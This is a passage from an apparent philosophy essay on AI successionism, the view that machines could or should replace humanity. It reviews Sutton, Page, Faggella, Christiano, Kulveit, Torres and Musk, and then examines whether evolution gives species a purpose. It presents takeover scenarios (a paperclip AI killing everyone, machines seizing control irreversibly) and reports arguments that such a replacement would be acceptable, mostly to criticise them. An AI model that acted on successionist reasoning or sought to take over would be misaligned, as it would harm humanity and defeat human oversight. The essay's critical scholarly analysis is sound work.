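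Cohen's conservatism provides another reason for the last of these answers, one that does not depend on naturalness. Someone can think humanity is worth keeping and still accept everything Shiller says about how well machines might live.

### Sutton, Page and Faggella

Several people in the technology industry have defended succession without an argument as detailed as Shiller's. In a 2015 talk, the AI researcher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked his audience to suppose that AI killed everyone, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". In 2023 he said that "we should not resist succession". When asked about this for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he answered, "Biological extinction, that's not the point," and said that our understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without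 meat humans".

Sutton's list does not include happiness. If understanding is what matters, a miserable civilisation of brilliant machines might count as a success. He mentioned consciousness but added "if you will", so it is unclear how much he would insist on it.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". According to Jacobin, he has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "sentimental nonsense". In 2015, he accused Elon Musk of speciesism when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. But even if superintelligent AI is the next step in evolution, it does not follow that anyone should help bring it about.

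The physicist Guillaume Verdon makes a similar argument from thermodynamics. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Writing as Beff Jezos, he argued that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that we should speed this up. Hurricanes also capture energy and turn it into entropy, but nobody thinks we should encourage them. Like Mautner, Verdon needs a moral premise that physics cannot supply.

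Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective. He organises events and a podcast, The Trajectory, on what should come after humanity, and he defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. It must be conscious and autopoietic, by which he means that it keeps creating new abilities and forms for itself. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told a symposium that consciousness is a flame and humanity is the torch that carries it for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine.

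A machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would be a disaster by Faggella's criteria. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but notes that he would still accept humanity's replacement.

His second trait is harder to justify. He imagines successors "above man as man is above rodents", which resembles Spencer's ranking of higher and lower beings. We don't usually think people with more abilities matter more. A mathematician's toothache, for example, is no worse than anyone else's. Faggella could reply that greater minds might enjoy deeper experiences than we do, as we probably enjoy deeper ones than mice. That may be true, but then the abilities would be valuable only as a means to those experiences.

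David Shapiro, in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), writes that he once believed something similar. He finds it hard to deny that machines could surpass us, since he sees nothing physically special about human beings. But he now disagrees with Faggella's further claim that we have a duty to create a superior species and step aside. Even if machines are bound to surpass us, that alone does not give us such a duty.

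### Successors as insurance

In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed artificial successors as a last resort. They agree that human extinction would be a tragedy, but say a pandemic or runaway climate change might cause it despite our best efforts. They suggest preparing artificial beings that could take over if that happened.

In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler worries that the money and effort needed to create successors might be better spent on preventing extinction. He also doubts that this insurance against extinction would cover every case, since a hostile superintelligence might interfere with the plan because it wanted the computers our successors needed. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that successors already in place might be able to stop it. Erler points out that friendly machines with that much power could presumably have saved humanity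 as well.

He accepts, however, that it could be irresponsible to make no plan for failure. The proposal is in one respect easier to accept than Shiller's, because the humans would already be gone, so the machines would take nothing from them. Someone could think that replacing humanity is a terrible idea and still prefer thoughtful machines to an empty planet, but that preference makes sense only if the machines' existence would be worth something.

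### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined "a Disneyland without children", a society with highly advanced technology and great wealth but no conscious beings to enjoy them.

Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for successors of this kind. Erler explains why this is less strange than it sounds. On one theory of personal identity, a person survives as long as someone has enough of their memories, beliefs and desires, with each stage connected to the one before. If an unconscious machine could have these, a person might survive as that machine. Some philosophers also think that knowledge, achievement and getting what one wants are good for a person regardless of what that person feels, so surviving as the machine might be good for them.

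Erler is not persuaded. He thinks few people would choose to live longer if the extra years were like sleepwalking. The sleepwalker might become a superb pianist or finish a great novel, but no conscious being would ever hear the music or read the book. He reinterprets the proposal as a case for building conscious successors, and thinks researchers would then need a way to tell whether those successors were conscious.

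It may be very difficult to tell whether an artificial successor is conscious. Shiller relies on the comparison with animals, but animals don't learn to express pain by reading about it. Today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they would probably describe feelings whether or not they had any. Functionalists, however, think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on whether it is made of cells. If they are right, there is no general reason why a machine could not be conscious, but any particular machine still might not be. A mistake could leave the world to successors that experience nothing, an outcome Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children.

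### What the successors would want

A conscious successor might still care about nothing that we recognise as good. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an extreme case, in which an AI designed to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art, takes no interest in philosophy, and destroys all records of human history to use their atoms. Alexander supposes that this AI isn't conscious, but even if it enjoyed every paperclip, most people would think that something had gone badly wrong.

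In a 2018 essay, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when we should be happy for machines to control the future. We might be happy because they shared our preferences and did what we wanted, or because they flourished in their own way with different preferences. He treated the second outcome as a possible fallback if people failed to build machines that shared human aims, and he called for more work on the question.

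Christiano disagreed with people who would be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. We can think that a being's welfare counts without wanting it to run the world, as most of us do with many human beings.

Uncertainty about what machines would want affects a common argument for slowing AI development. The argument is that a machine takeover, like an asteroid strike, would destroy humanity's whole future, so even a small reduction in that risk is worth a long delay. Some utilitarians object that an asteroid would leave no civilisation at all, whereas machines might build one that spread through the galaxy. The takeover would be dreadful for the people it killed, but they argue that in the long run it would resemble one generation replacing another, and that anyone who thinks the future would be lost is relying on a preference for our own species. They add that delay would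 harm people alive now if AI would soon cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them.

One reply is that nobody knows whether a machine civilisation would have any value. The objectors answer that it might be worth more or less than ours, and that we have no reason to assume it would be worth less.

Human and machine civilisation are less alike than this argument requires. We have seen that human civilisation contains friendship and music, as well as factory farms, but we have never seen a machine civilisation, and many of the goals a machine might end up with would have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. If humans stay in control, they can also learn more and still hand over later if they find that machines would do better, but they probably could not take control back from machines that had seized it. This is a reason to wait, though not for ever, even for someone who gives *Homo sapiens*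 no special weight.

Kulveit argues that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then proceed as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. Butler's sheep farm would be safe with a wise and gentle machine, but that does not mean it would be safe with whichever machine arrived first.

*Eigenism* (2026) argues that utilitarianism creates what it calls the temptation of replacement. If digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy than people, a utilitarian may come to see humanity as an obstacle. The paper proposes a different measure, in which individuals, human or artificial, matter most to the community when they contribute something irreplaceable. The measure draws on the Shapley value, a method for dividing credit in a group by averaging what each member adds. Under this measure, a billion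 interchangeable AI agents would count for much less than a billion different people.

This discourages anyone from flooding the world with copies. But it has an unpleasant implication for an ordinary person in a crowded city, who may bring very little that others could not. Most people think her life matters just as much as a rare genius's, even if the community would miss the genius more.

### Whether anyone has agreed

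Shiller would let people have biological children if they wanted them. This protects their freedom, but it also means that humanity would end only if almost everyone came to agree with him, since a few thousand people who kept raising families might keep the species going. Very few people agree with him now. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone trying to bring about succession would need force or trickery. Torres goes further in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), claiming that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. Nobody has surveyed the whole world on this, but most people probably would not be in favour.

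A successionist could point out that people have never waited for everyone's permission before changing the world, and that nobody voted on the steam engine, for example. But the steam engine didn't stop the people who disliked it from having grandchildren. The comparison becomes weaker the more a change threatens to take away everything that others care about.

Kulveit also argues that even people who agreed among themselves would have no right to decide for all future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. This is less convincing because, as Narveson would point out, if nobody has children, there are no future humans whose rights we have ignored. Our ancestors also wanted many things of us that we feel free to refuse, such as keeping their religion.

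Replacement might also happen without anyone choosing it. *Eigenism* warns that economic forces could erode human influence while people stood by. Suppose machines outbid people for land and electricity, and couples had fewer children because they could not afford a home. Each couple would have made its own decision, but this would be very different from the case in which everyone freely decides to be the last generation.

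Some people expect humanity to lose control to AI and have stopped objecting. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes a man at a large AI company who expected a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over humanity permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this future, in which people survive without power, but that he could see no other option and it was much better than everyone dying. People can accept an outcome they think is unstoppable without consenting to it, and his own work may help make this one unstoppable.

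### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit suggests a psychological explanation for the appeal of successionism. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. The idea that machines are our rightful heirs relieves this tension by letting them see their work as heroic and themselves as on the right side of history. He thinks such ideas spread because they ease discomfort, whether or not they are true, and that they build on attitudes people already hold, including disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice and faith in progress.

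Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but says that his explanation of why people believe it does not show it to be false. He puts most of his counter-arguments in an appendix. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who warn of AI's dangers. The objection is fair, since it is also flattering to believe that the world is in peril and that one's own research might save it.

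The explanation may still be useful to someone drawn to the idea. If a new theory of value makes an engineer's job a moral triumph, she has some reason to check the theory again, because she has a personal interest in believing it.

### The public dispute of 2025 and 2026

Successionism drew wider attention in 2025. Frank Landymore reported for Futurism that the author David A. Price had described a group of "cheerful apocalyptics" in the AI industry in a *Wall Street Journal* essay. That September, Faggella held his symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox and met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella remarked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

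At drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive. He said that AI had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a well-sealed library would also preserve human writing, so by his reasoning it would carry on the human spirit nearly as well.

Samuel's own objection resembles Williams's. When people say that a more valuable species should replace us, she asks to whom it would be more valuable, since value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who claims to judge from the point of view of the universe. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too, so her objection doesn't settle how to weigh their interests against ours once they exist. Samuel doesn't want to keep humanity as it is. She points out that people have always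 changed themselves, as when they took up a farming diet that reshaped their jaws, and she wants a humanism that includes a way to judge which changes to welcome.

In October 2026, Torres complained in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that reports like Samuel's understate the problem. Successionists want to build beings that displace us. Many people in Silicon Valley who reject this still hope to become something other than human, by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers. Torres argues that both groups want a posthuman species to replace ours and disagree only about where it should come from.

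Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is one of Torres's examples. In a 2017 blog post, he wrote that humans could either start digital intelligence and then fade away or find a way to merge with it. On 1 May 2026, according to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. These statements are compatible if people who merge with machines are still people, which Torres doubts.

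Someone who wants to live on as a computer program is trying to survive, whereas someone who builds a separate being to take over is not. Panickssery could accept the first and reject the second. This difference matters more than Torres allows, even if Torres is right that a biologist might classify uploaded minds as something other than *Homo sapiens*. Torres also acknowledges that some people hold a coexistence view, on which posthumans would live alongside ordinary humans, but finds it implausible because such powerful beings would have no use for us and would want our resources. They might, but people keep many animals that they have no use for, though they have also wiped out many others. Someone can hold the coexistence view without wanting humanity to disappear, even though the view doesn't guarantee our safety.

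The dispute reached a much larger audience on 5 October 2026, when Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that humans are building a successor species. Earlier that year, Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. If so, Musk had moved much closer to the position Page took in their earlier dispute.

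In the post, Musk gives humanity the purpose of starting up something else and judges our success by whether we achieve it, though he does not say there that humans should die out. A bootloader has that purpose because a programmer wrote it to do that job, but nobody designed humans to do it, so Musk would have to find our purpose somewhere else, and the usual candidate is evolution.

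## Whether natural selection gives a species a purpose

People who look to evolution for a species' purpose can point out that natural selection seems to give organs their functions. Whether it also gives a whole species a function depends on what a function is and what selection acts on.

### What gives a thing a function

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump, so pumping is the heart's function.

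By this definition, reproduction would seem to be the function of a species, since there are tigers today only because tigers reproduce. But the definition would also make heating wood the function of a forest fire, since the fire keeps going because it heats the wood around it, and nobody thinks that fires are for heating wood. Christopher Boorse gave a similar counterexample in 1976, a hose that leaks poisonous gas. The leak continues because the gas knocks out the scientist who comes to mend the hose, but knocking people out is not the leak's function.

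Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided these cases by tying functions to natural selection. On their selected-effect theory, the heart's function is to pump because ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited the same kind of heart. The leak has no function because it has no such history. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry, even though it fails to perform it.

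On this view, functions can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of feathers, which may have spread at first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. Some theorists therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. A whole species could have a function only if there had been a population of species, some of which lasted longer or split into new species more often than others because of something they did.

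In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a theory of function that ignores history. For him, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, so the heart's function is its contribution to supplying the tissues with oxygen. A species can easily have a function in this sense. Salmon, for example, carry nutrients from the sea up into rivers and so help feed the forests along the banks. But under this theory the tuberculosis bacterium can also have a function in a patient's death. Cummins accepted that his theory has no place for malfunction. A heart that cannot pump lacks that function, and by the same reasoning a species that died out would not have failed at anything.

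In more recent theories, which philosophers call organisational, a part of a self-maintaining system has a function if it helps to maintain the system and the system in turn maintains the part. The heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and that blood brings oxygen to the heart's own muscle. Reproduction is a problem for these theories because it usually does nothing to maintain the parent. Their defenders can treat parents and offspring as one system that lasts for many generations, but Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that the theory then has the same structure as Wright's.

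One could argue from the organisational theory that a species maintains itself by producing new members. If so, the members' reproduction would have a function, because it would help to maintain the species, but the species itself would have no function. Similarly, a tiger's heart has a function in the tiger, but the tiger has no function unless it belongs to a larger system, as a worker bee belongs to a colony.

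### For the good of the species

Many biologists once assumed that animals behave in ways that benefit their species. V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed this idea into a detailed theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals limit their breeding when they risk exhausting their food. He thought that gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let the animals judge how crowded they were. In his theory, populations that limited their breeding would outlast the others, which would starve.

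The difficulty is that restraint also benefits those who do not practise it. Suppose that the birds on an island each rear two chicks when they could rear three. A bird with a gene for rearing three leaves one and a half times as many offspring as each of its neighbours. If one bird in a thousand starts with the gene, about half the population will have it after 17 generations. The food may then run out for all the birds, including the restrained ones.

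In 1964, John Maynard Smith examined whether competition between groups could preserve a trait that helps the group but puts the individuals who carry it at a disadvantage within the group. He imagined mice living in haystacks, each colonised at the start of the season by a single female that has already mated. Timid mice share food and fill the haystack with more offspring, but aggressive mice take over any haystack that contains both types. The timid type can therefore survive only if many haystacks have no aggressive mice and few mice move between haystacks. He concluded that selection between groups was possible but needed unusual conditions.

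George Williams made a broader criticism in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), which distinguishes a herd of fast deer from a fast herd of deer. Each deer runs quickly because its faster ancestors escaped from predators. Speed is an adaptation of the individual deer, and the herd moves quickly and loses few members as a by-product. The apparent restraint of birds in laying few eggs has a similar explanation. Swifts usually lay two or three eggs, and when the ornithologist Christopher Perrins added chicks to make broods of four, the parents reared fewer on average because they could not feed them all. Laying only three eggs therefore serves the swift's own reproduction.

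Williams's distinction matters for the claim that species have a purpose. Tigers' reproduction keeps their species going, just as the speed of deer keeps the herd going. But each tiger has reproductive organs because they helped its ancestors leave offspring. If the survival of the species is a by-product of this, it is not the function of tigers' reproduction, just as thumping is not the function of the heart.

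Selection can favour what is good for a group when its members have little opportunity to compete with each other. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred hens by selecting the most productive cages instead of the most productive birds. Hens that laid well by attacking their neighbours no longer had an advantage, and within a few generations yearly deaths in the crowded cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent. As Woodford explains in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (2016), Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen think a group can have a purpose of its own, but only if competition within it is negligible. A honeybee colony may come close to meeting this condition, because most workers do not breed and the colony depends on the queen. A species is far from meeting it, because its members compete for the same food, nest sites and mates, and are usually each other's closest rivals.

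### The sex ratio

In most species, about half the young are male. If selection favoured whatever was best for the species, most animals would probably have far more daughters than sons, because the number of young usually depends on the number of females, and one male can fertilise many females. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation for the even ratio in 1930.

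Suppose a population has 100 adults, each female has four young, and there are always enough males to mate with all the females.

| | 90 females, 10 males | 50 females, 50 males |
|---|---|---|
| Young born | 360 | 200 |
| Average young per female | 4 | 4 |
| Average young per male | 36 | 4 |

The population with 90 females produces 80 per cent more young. But only ten males father all 360, so each male has on average nine times as many young as each female. If the ratio stays the same in the next generation, a mother who has four daughters can expect 16 grandchildren, and one who has four sons can expect 144. Genes that lead parents to have more sons will therefore spread, and the proportion of males will rise. At 60 females to 40 males, a son still has on average one and a half times as many young as a daughter. The advantage of having sons disappears only when the numbers are equal, and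 if males become more common than females, parents who have daughters have the advantage.

Selection has then reduced the young born to 100 adults from 360 to 200. This might not matter to a population that has already filled its habitat, where most of the extra young would die anyway. But a population recovering from a disaster would benefit from the extra females, and selection would still push it back towards an even ratio. (Fisher put the point in terms of what parents spend, so if a son costs twice as much to raise as a daughter, his argument predicts half as many sons.)

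Exceptions to the even sex ratio also fit Fisher's reasoning. In some fig wasps, a single mother lays all the eggs in a fig, and her sons mate with her daughters before the daughters fly away. Extra sons would only compete with their brothers, so she does best with a few sons and many daughters. William Hamilton explained such cases in 1967. Some biologists describe them as selection between groups, since figs with more daughters send out more wasps. Even so, the ratio depends on how many mothers share a fig, not on what would be best for the species.

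The sex ratio is also a problem for the selected-effect theory of functions. In Fisher's population, having sons is an advantage only while sons are scarce, so it is hard to say which effect selection favoured them for. Joshua Christie and his colleagues argued in 2022 that the theory cannot explain most biological traits, because the value of a trait so often depends on how common it is. The philosopher Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if populations with such traits usually settle into a stable balance, as Fisher's does.

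### Adaptations that endanger a population

Selection can slow a population's growth, and it can even cause extinction. In what biologists call evolutionary suicide, a trait spreads because it benefits the individuals that carry it and then drives the population to extinction.

Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed something like this in the laboratory in 2003. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, thousands of cells gather into a mound, where some turn into tough spores and many others die. Certain mutants form more than their share of the spores in a mixed mound but form few or none by themselves. Fiegna and Velicer put small numbers of these mutants among normal cells, then repeatedly starved and regrew the populations. The mutants became common. Some populations then collapsed because too few cells were left to form spores, and a few died out.

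Genes that distort the sex ratio could have a similar effect. In many animals, a father passes his Y chromosome to his sons and his X to his daughters. A mutant Y that disables sperm carrying an X would therefore give its bearer only sons. If he has as many young as other males, he has twice as many sons, and they all inherit the mutant Y, so the ratio of mutant to normal Ys doubles every generation. If one male in a thousand carries the mutant at first, about half of all males carry it after ten generations, when only a quarter of the young are female. After twenty generations, about one young animal in 2,000 is female, and the population is close to extinction.

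In 1977 the geneticist Terrence Lyttle showed that this could happen. He attached a distorting gene to the Y chromosome of fruit flies, and caged populations died out for lack of females. In 2010 Tom Price and his colleagues found that a distorting X chromosome, which causes a shortage of males, could also destroy laboratory populations of another fruit fly species if each female mated only once.

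Wild species seldom seem to die this way, partly because selection strongly favours any gene that restores the rarer sex. On the Samoan island of Savai'i, a bacterium that kills male embryos had left a species of butterfly with about one male for every hundred females. A gene that protects males then spread, and within about ten generations males made up around 40 per cent of the butterflies. The gene probably helped the population, but it spread because the few sons that survived had so many females to mate with.

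Nobody knows how often evolutionary suicide has occurred in nature, because a population that dies out leaves little evidence of which gene was responsible. But a few laboratory cases are enough to show that adaptation can drive a population to extinction. The bacteria that took over the mounds were better adapted than their rivals in that they reproduced more, and their spread wiped out the population.

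### Selection among species

None of this rules out selection among species. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its variations, and survives or multiplies at a rate that depends on them. Species vary, and they multiply by splitting. If some feature makes species less likely to die out or more likely to split, and new species inherit it, species with that feature should become more common.

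Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, uses "species sorting" for any difference in the rates at which species arise and die out that is due to their biology. If the difference depends on a feature of the species as a whole, such as the size of the area where it lives, he calls it "species selection" in the strict sense. If it depends on a feature of individual organisms, such as body size, he calls it "effect macroevolution".

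Jablonski had provided the most influential evidence for strict species selection thirty years earlier. He studied fossil snails and bivalves from the late Cretaceous, the period that ended when the large dinosaurs died out, along what are now the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States. Species that lived along more of the coast tended to last longer, which makes sense because a local disaster is less likely to reach all of a widespread species. To test whether new species inherited the size of their range, he compared pairs of closely related species, treating the older one as the parent. Widespread parent species tended to have widespread descendants.

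Webb and Gaston (2003), in *On the Heritability of Geographic Range Sizes*, looked for the same pattern in 103 pairs of living bird species that are each other's closest relatives. They measured how unequal the two ranges were by dividing the smaller by the larger and subtracting the result from 1. If one species occupies 20 squares on a map and the other 80, the score is 0.75. When the smaller range is a random fraction of the larger, the average score is slightly below 0.5. If species inherited range size, most pairs would score lower than this. Instead, 61 pairs scored higher than expected, 36 lower, and six matched.

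Webb and Gaston also noticed that Jablonski's original method would have made range size seem inherited in their birds. Most species have small ranges, and the many pairs with two small ranges can produce a correlation by themselves. They concluded that Jablonski had probably overestimated the inheritance in molluscs. But a later reanalysis of the molluscs used a randomisation test, which compares the real pairs with pairs formed by chance, and still found that related species had similar range sizes. It also found that range size predicted extinction better than the way the larvae developed. This matters because larvae that drift for weeks can spread a species along a coast, so the real cause might have been a feature of the individual animals.

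Average range size can also change for reasons unrelated to selection. In the Cretaceous snails it rose substantially just before and during the mass extinction. Species with small ranges may have died out, surviving species may have spread, or widespread species may have arrived from elsewhere. *Using the Price Equation to Quantify Species Selection and Other Macroevolutionary Forces* uses an equation from evolutionary theory to separate these effects in the snails and bivalves.

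The nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes, provides evidence of another kind. Many of its plants are self-incompatible, meaning that they reject their own pollen and need another plant's to produce seeds. A mutant that accepts its own pollen has an immediate advantage. Other things being equal, a plant that cannot fertilise itself passes on one set of genes through its seeds and, on average, another through pollen that reaches other plants. A plant that fertilises itself passes on two sets through its seeds and can still pass on a third through pollen that reaches other plants. Nightshades have often lost self-incompatibility, and there is no sign that any has regained it, so it is puzzling that so many still have it.

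Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues, in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010), explained this by differences between species. They used a family tree of nightshades to estimate how quickly each kind of lineage split and died out, and how often lineages lost self-incompatibility. Self-incompatible lineages gained species faster overall, which could make up for the steady loss of self-incompatibility. This is probably because plants that fertilise themselves produce less varied offspring, and so are less likely to cope when conditions change.

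The method they used can give false positives. For example, if mountain nightshades split into new species quickly because valleys isolate their populations, and also happen to be self-incompatible, a simple model might attribute the fast splitting to self-incompatibility. Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*, therefore fitted 29 models to data on 651 of the family's roughly 3,000 species, including models with an unknown factor. The unknown factor clearly mattered, but self-incompatible lineages still gained species faster. The number of chromosome sets, which had seemed important when considered alone, mattered less. These results strengthen the case, though a family tree of living species contains no direct record of the species that died out.

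### What selection among species could explain

If Goldberg and her colleagues are right, one reason that many nightshades are self-incompatible today is that lineages with this trait died out less often or split more often. A supporter of the selected-effect theory could say that the trait has a function for the lineage as well as for the plant. This is probably the best case for a biological purpose above the level of the organism. But the function would belong to self-incompatibility, and the species, like the tiger, would have features with functions without having a function itself.

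In Jablonski's terms, the nightshades are also a case of effect macroevolution, because individual plants reject pollen, so their species need not have evolved as units. A sieve that separates gravel from sand keeps the large stones, but being large does not become their purpose. Differences in extinction could sort species in much the same way, keeping those whose members happened to have useful features.

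Selection among species also has little opportunity to build anything complicated. An annual plant can go through a million generations before its species splits. Richard Dawkins accepted that species selection might help to explain which species exist, but not hearts, eyes or echolocation. Elisabeth Lloyd and Stephen Jay Gould agreed about hearts and eyes, but replied that a theory of evolution has many other things to explain. They were right, since the pattern of life on Earth is worth explaining even if no species as a whole has complex adaptations for surviving.

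Success in this process would be an odd purpose to adopt in any case. A lineage can gain species because they rarely die out or because they split often enough to more than replace those that do. A short-lived species that leaves five daughter species does better than one that survives unchanged for ten million years and leaves none. By this measure *Homo sapiens* has had no success so far, because it has produced no daughter species, and people could change that by dividing into populations that never had children together.

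### How long species last

Fossils suggest that an average species lasts between one and ten million years. Mammal species seem to have lasted about one or two million, and many marine invertebrates several times as long. Sagan's figure of ten million years for humanity is therefore at the upper end of this range. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million years.

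These figures are rough. Palaeontologists recognise fossil species by their shape, so they may mistake gradual change for the end of one species and the start of another. They also miss many species that were rare or lasted only a short time, which makes the average seem longer than it was. "Living fossils" such as horseshoe crabs belong to very old groups, but the species alive today are much younger.

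In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared how long thousands of fossil groups, mostly genera and families, had lasted. He found that within each kind of organism, an old group was about as likely to die out as a young one. If the same is true of mammal species and their average duration is a million years, a new species and one that has already lasted three million years each have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting another million.

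Later studies have found many exceptions, but Van Valen's pattern is a problem for the view that selection designs species to last. If it did, we might expect species to become harder to destroy as they accumulated adaptations. Van Valen suggested that organisms keep up without getting ahead because their rivals, predators and parasites are adapting too. A defender of the view could reply that species do become tougher but face ever tougher enemies, which may be true, but selection on individual organisms would explain it equally well.

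An average duration does not give a species a natural lifespan either. A mouse that dies at three has usually worn out because its body no longer repairs itself well, but nothing comparable happens to a species as a whole. Whether *Homo sapiens* ends next century or lasts for fifty million years, it will not have fallen short of a purpose or outlived one.

### Whether organisms exist to reproduce

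A defender of the argument might say that each organism, rather than the species, exists to reproduce. Biologists often speak this way, but they disagree about how literally to take it. Woodford illustrates the disagreement with a warbler that flew south from the biologist Ernst Mayr's New Hampshire home in August. Mayr thought the warbler had no real purpose. In his view, seasonal changes set off a genetic programme, which the warbler had because its ancestors with the same behaviour had reproduced successfully. Others treat purposes as a useful fiction that saves biologists from describing all the causes. Grafen and his allies think the purpose is real and that it is fitness.

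They argue that selection favours whatever increases fitness, whether or not it makes an animal happy, clever or long-lived. After enough generations, an organism's parts all work together to increase its fitness, as if the organism were choosing what would give it the most descendants. Worker ants seem to be an exception because they are sterile. Hamilton explained them with inclusive fitness, which also counts the offspring an animal helps its relatives to have, in proportion to how closely they are related. A worker that raises her mother's young helps to spread many of the genes she carries.

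The mathematicians Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak, among others, deny that evolution generally maximises inclusive fitness or anything else. When the value of a trait depends on what others are doing, a population may cycle without reaching a best design. Some male side-blotched lizards in California hold large territories, some guard a single mate, and some sneak in to mate with other males' partners. Each type does well against one of the others and badly against the third, so each keeps becoming more common and then rarer.

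Woodford objects to the idea of an ultimate purpose even where selection does produce good design. Warblers fly south to find insects, and he thinks this fully explains what the flight is for. An evolutionist can add that a fed warbler is more likely to breed, but a warbler must also hatch before it can eat. Following Foot and Thompson, who understand each activity through its place in the creature's life, Woodford sees reproduction as one vital activity among many. He says there is no biological answer to what reproduction itself is for. Saying that it spreads genes only raises the question of what spreading genes is for.

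This is convincing as an objection to treating reproduction as the point of an animal's life, but the Darwinian view has more in its favour than Woodford allows. Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to their home rivers, use up their own muscle on the journey, spawn and die within weeks. A male redback spider often somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and males that she eats tend to father more of her young. When survival and reproduction conflict, selection regularly favours reproduction, which explains features of these animals that would otherwise make little sense. So reproduction has a special place in explaining why organisms are as they are. But it would be hard to argue that the salmon's last month is the best part of its life, and it doesn't follow from reproduction's role in explaining organisms that it has a special place among the things that are good for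 them.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha proposed a test for when it is justified to talk of an organism's goals. He distinguished treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one, as people do when they speak of what Mother Nature wants. He thought it can be useful to treat an organism as an agent if it has what he called unity of purpose, which requires that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, so that they work together instead of against each other. Most organisms meet this condition fairly well. A fly with a distorting Y chromosome meets it less well, because the chromosome spreads by destroying half of the fly's sperm.

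Okasha was more doubtful about treating selection as an agent. An agent who wanted a population to grow would not change its sex ratio so that it produced 200 young instead of 360. If the agent instead wanted each parent to have as many grandchildren as possible, it would have a different goal for each parent, and many of those goals would conflict.

By Okasha's test, a species is a much worse candidate for a goal than an organism, because its members compete with each other. A peacock's lungs and legs evolved together and succeed or fail together, and we would call a tiger ill if its organs harmed each other. But a peacock's tail evolved to help it compete with other peacocks for mates, and the elephant seals in FitzPatrick's example crush pups of their own species.

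## Whether machines could share a biological purpose

A species is unlikely to have a goal, but someone may still believe that reproducing and adapting give living things a purpose or make them matter morally. If so, a machine that reproduced and adapted might have the same purpose and matter for the same reason.

### Hanson on descendants

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson says that evolved creatures reliably distrust rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He sees future AIs as our descendants rather than our rivals.

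Hanson argues that AIs can count as humanity's descendants even though they have no DNA and do not belong to *Homo sapiens*. He says that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, which covers evolution through DNA as only one case. A thing's descendants are later things that resemble it because of its influence and that tend to produce similar things in turn. If an apprentice learns a potter's way of shaping a bowl and teaches it to others, the apprentice is the potter's descendant in this sense. Hanson thinks that this kind of cultural evolution has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years.

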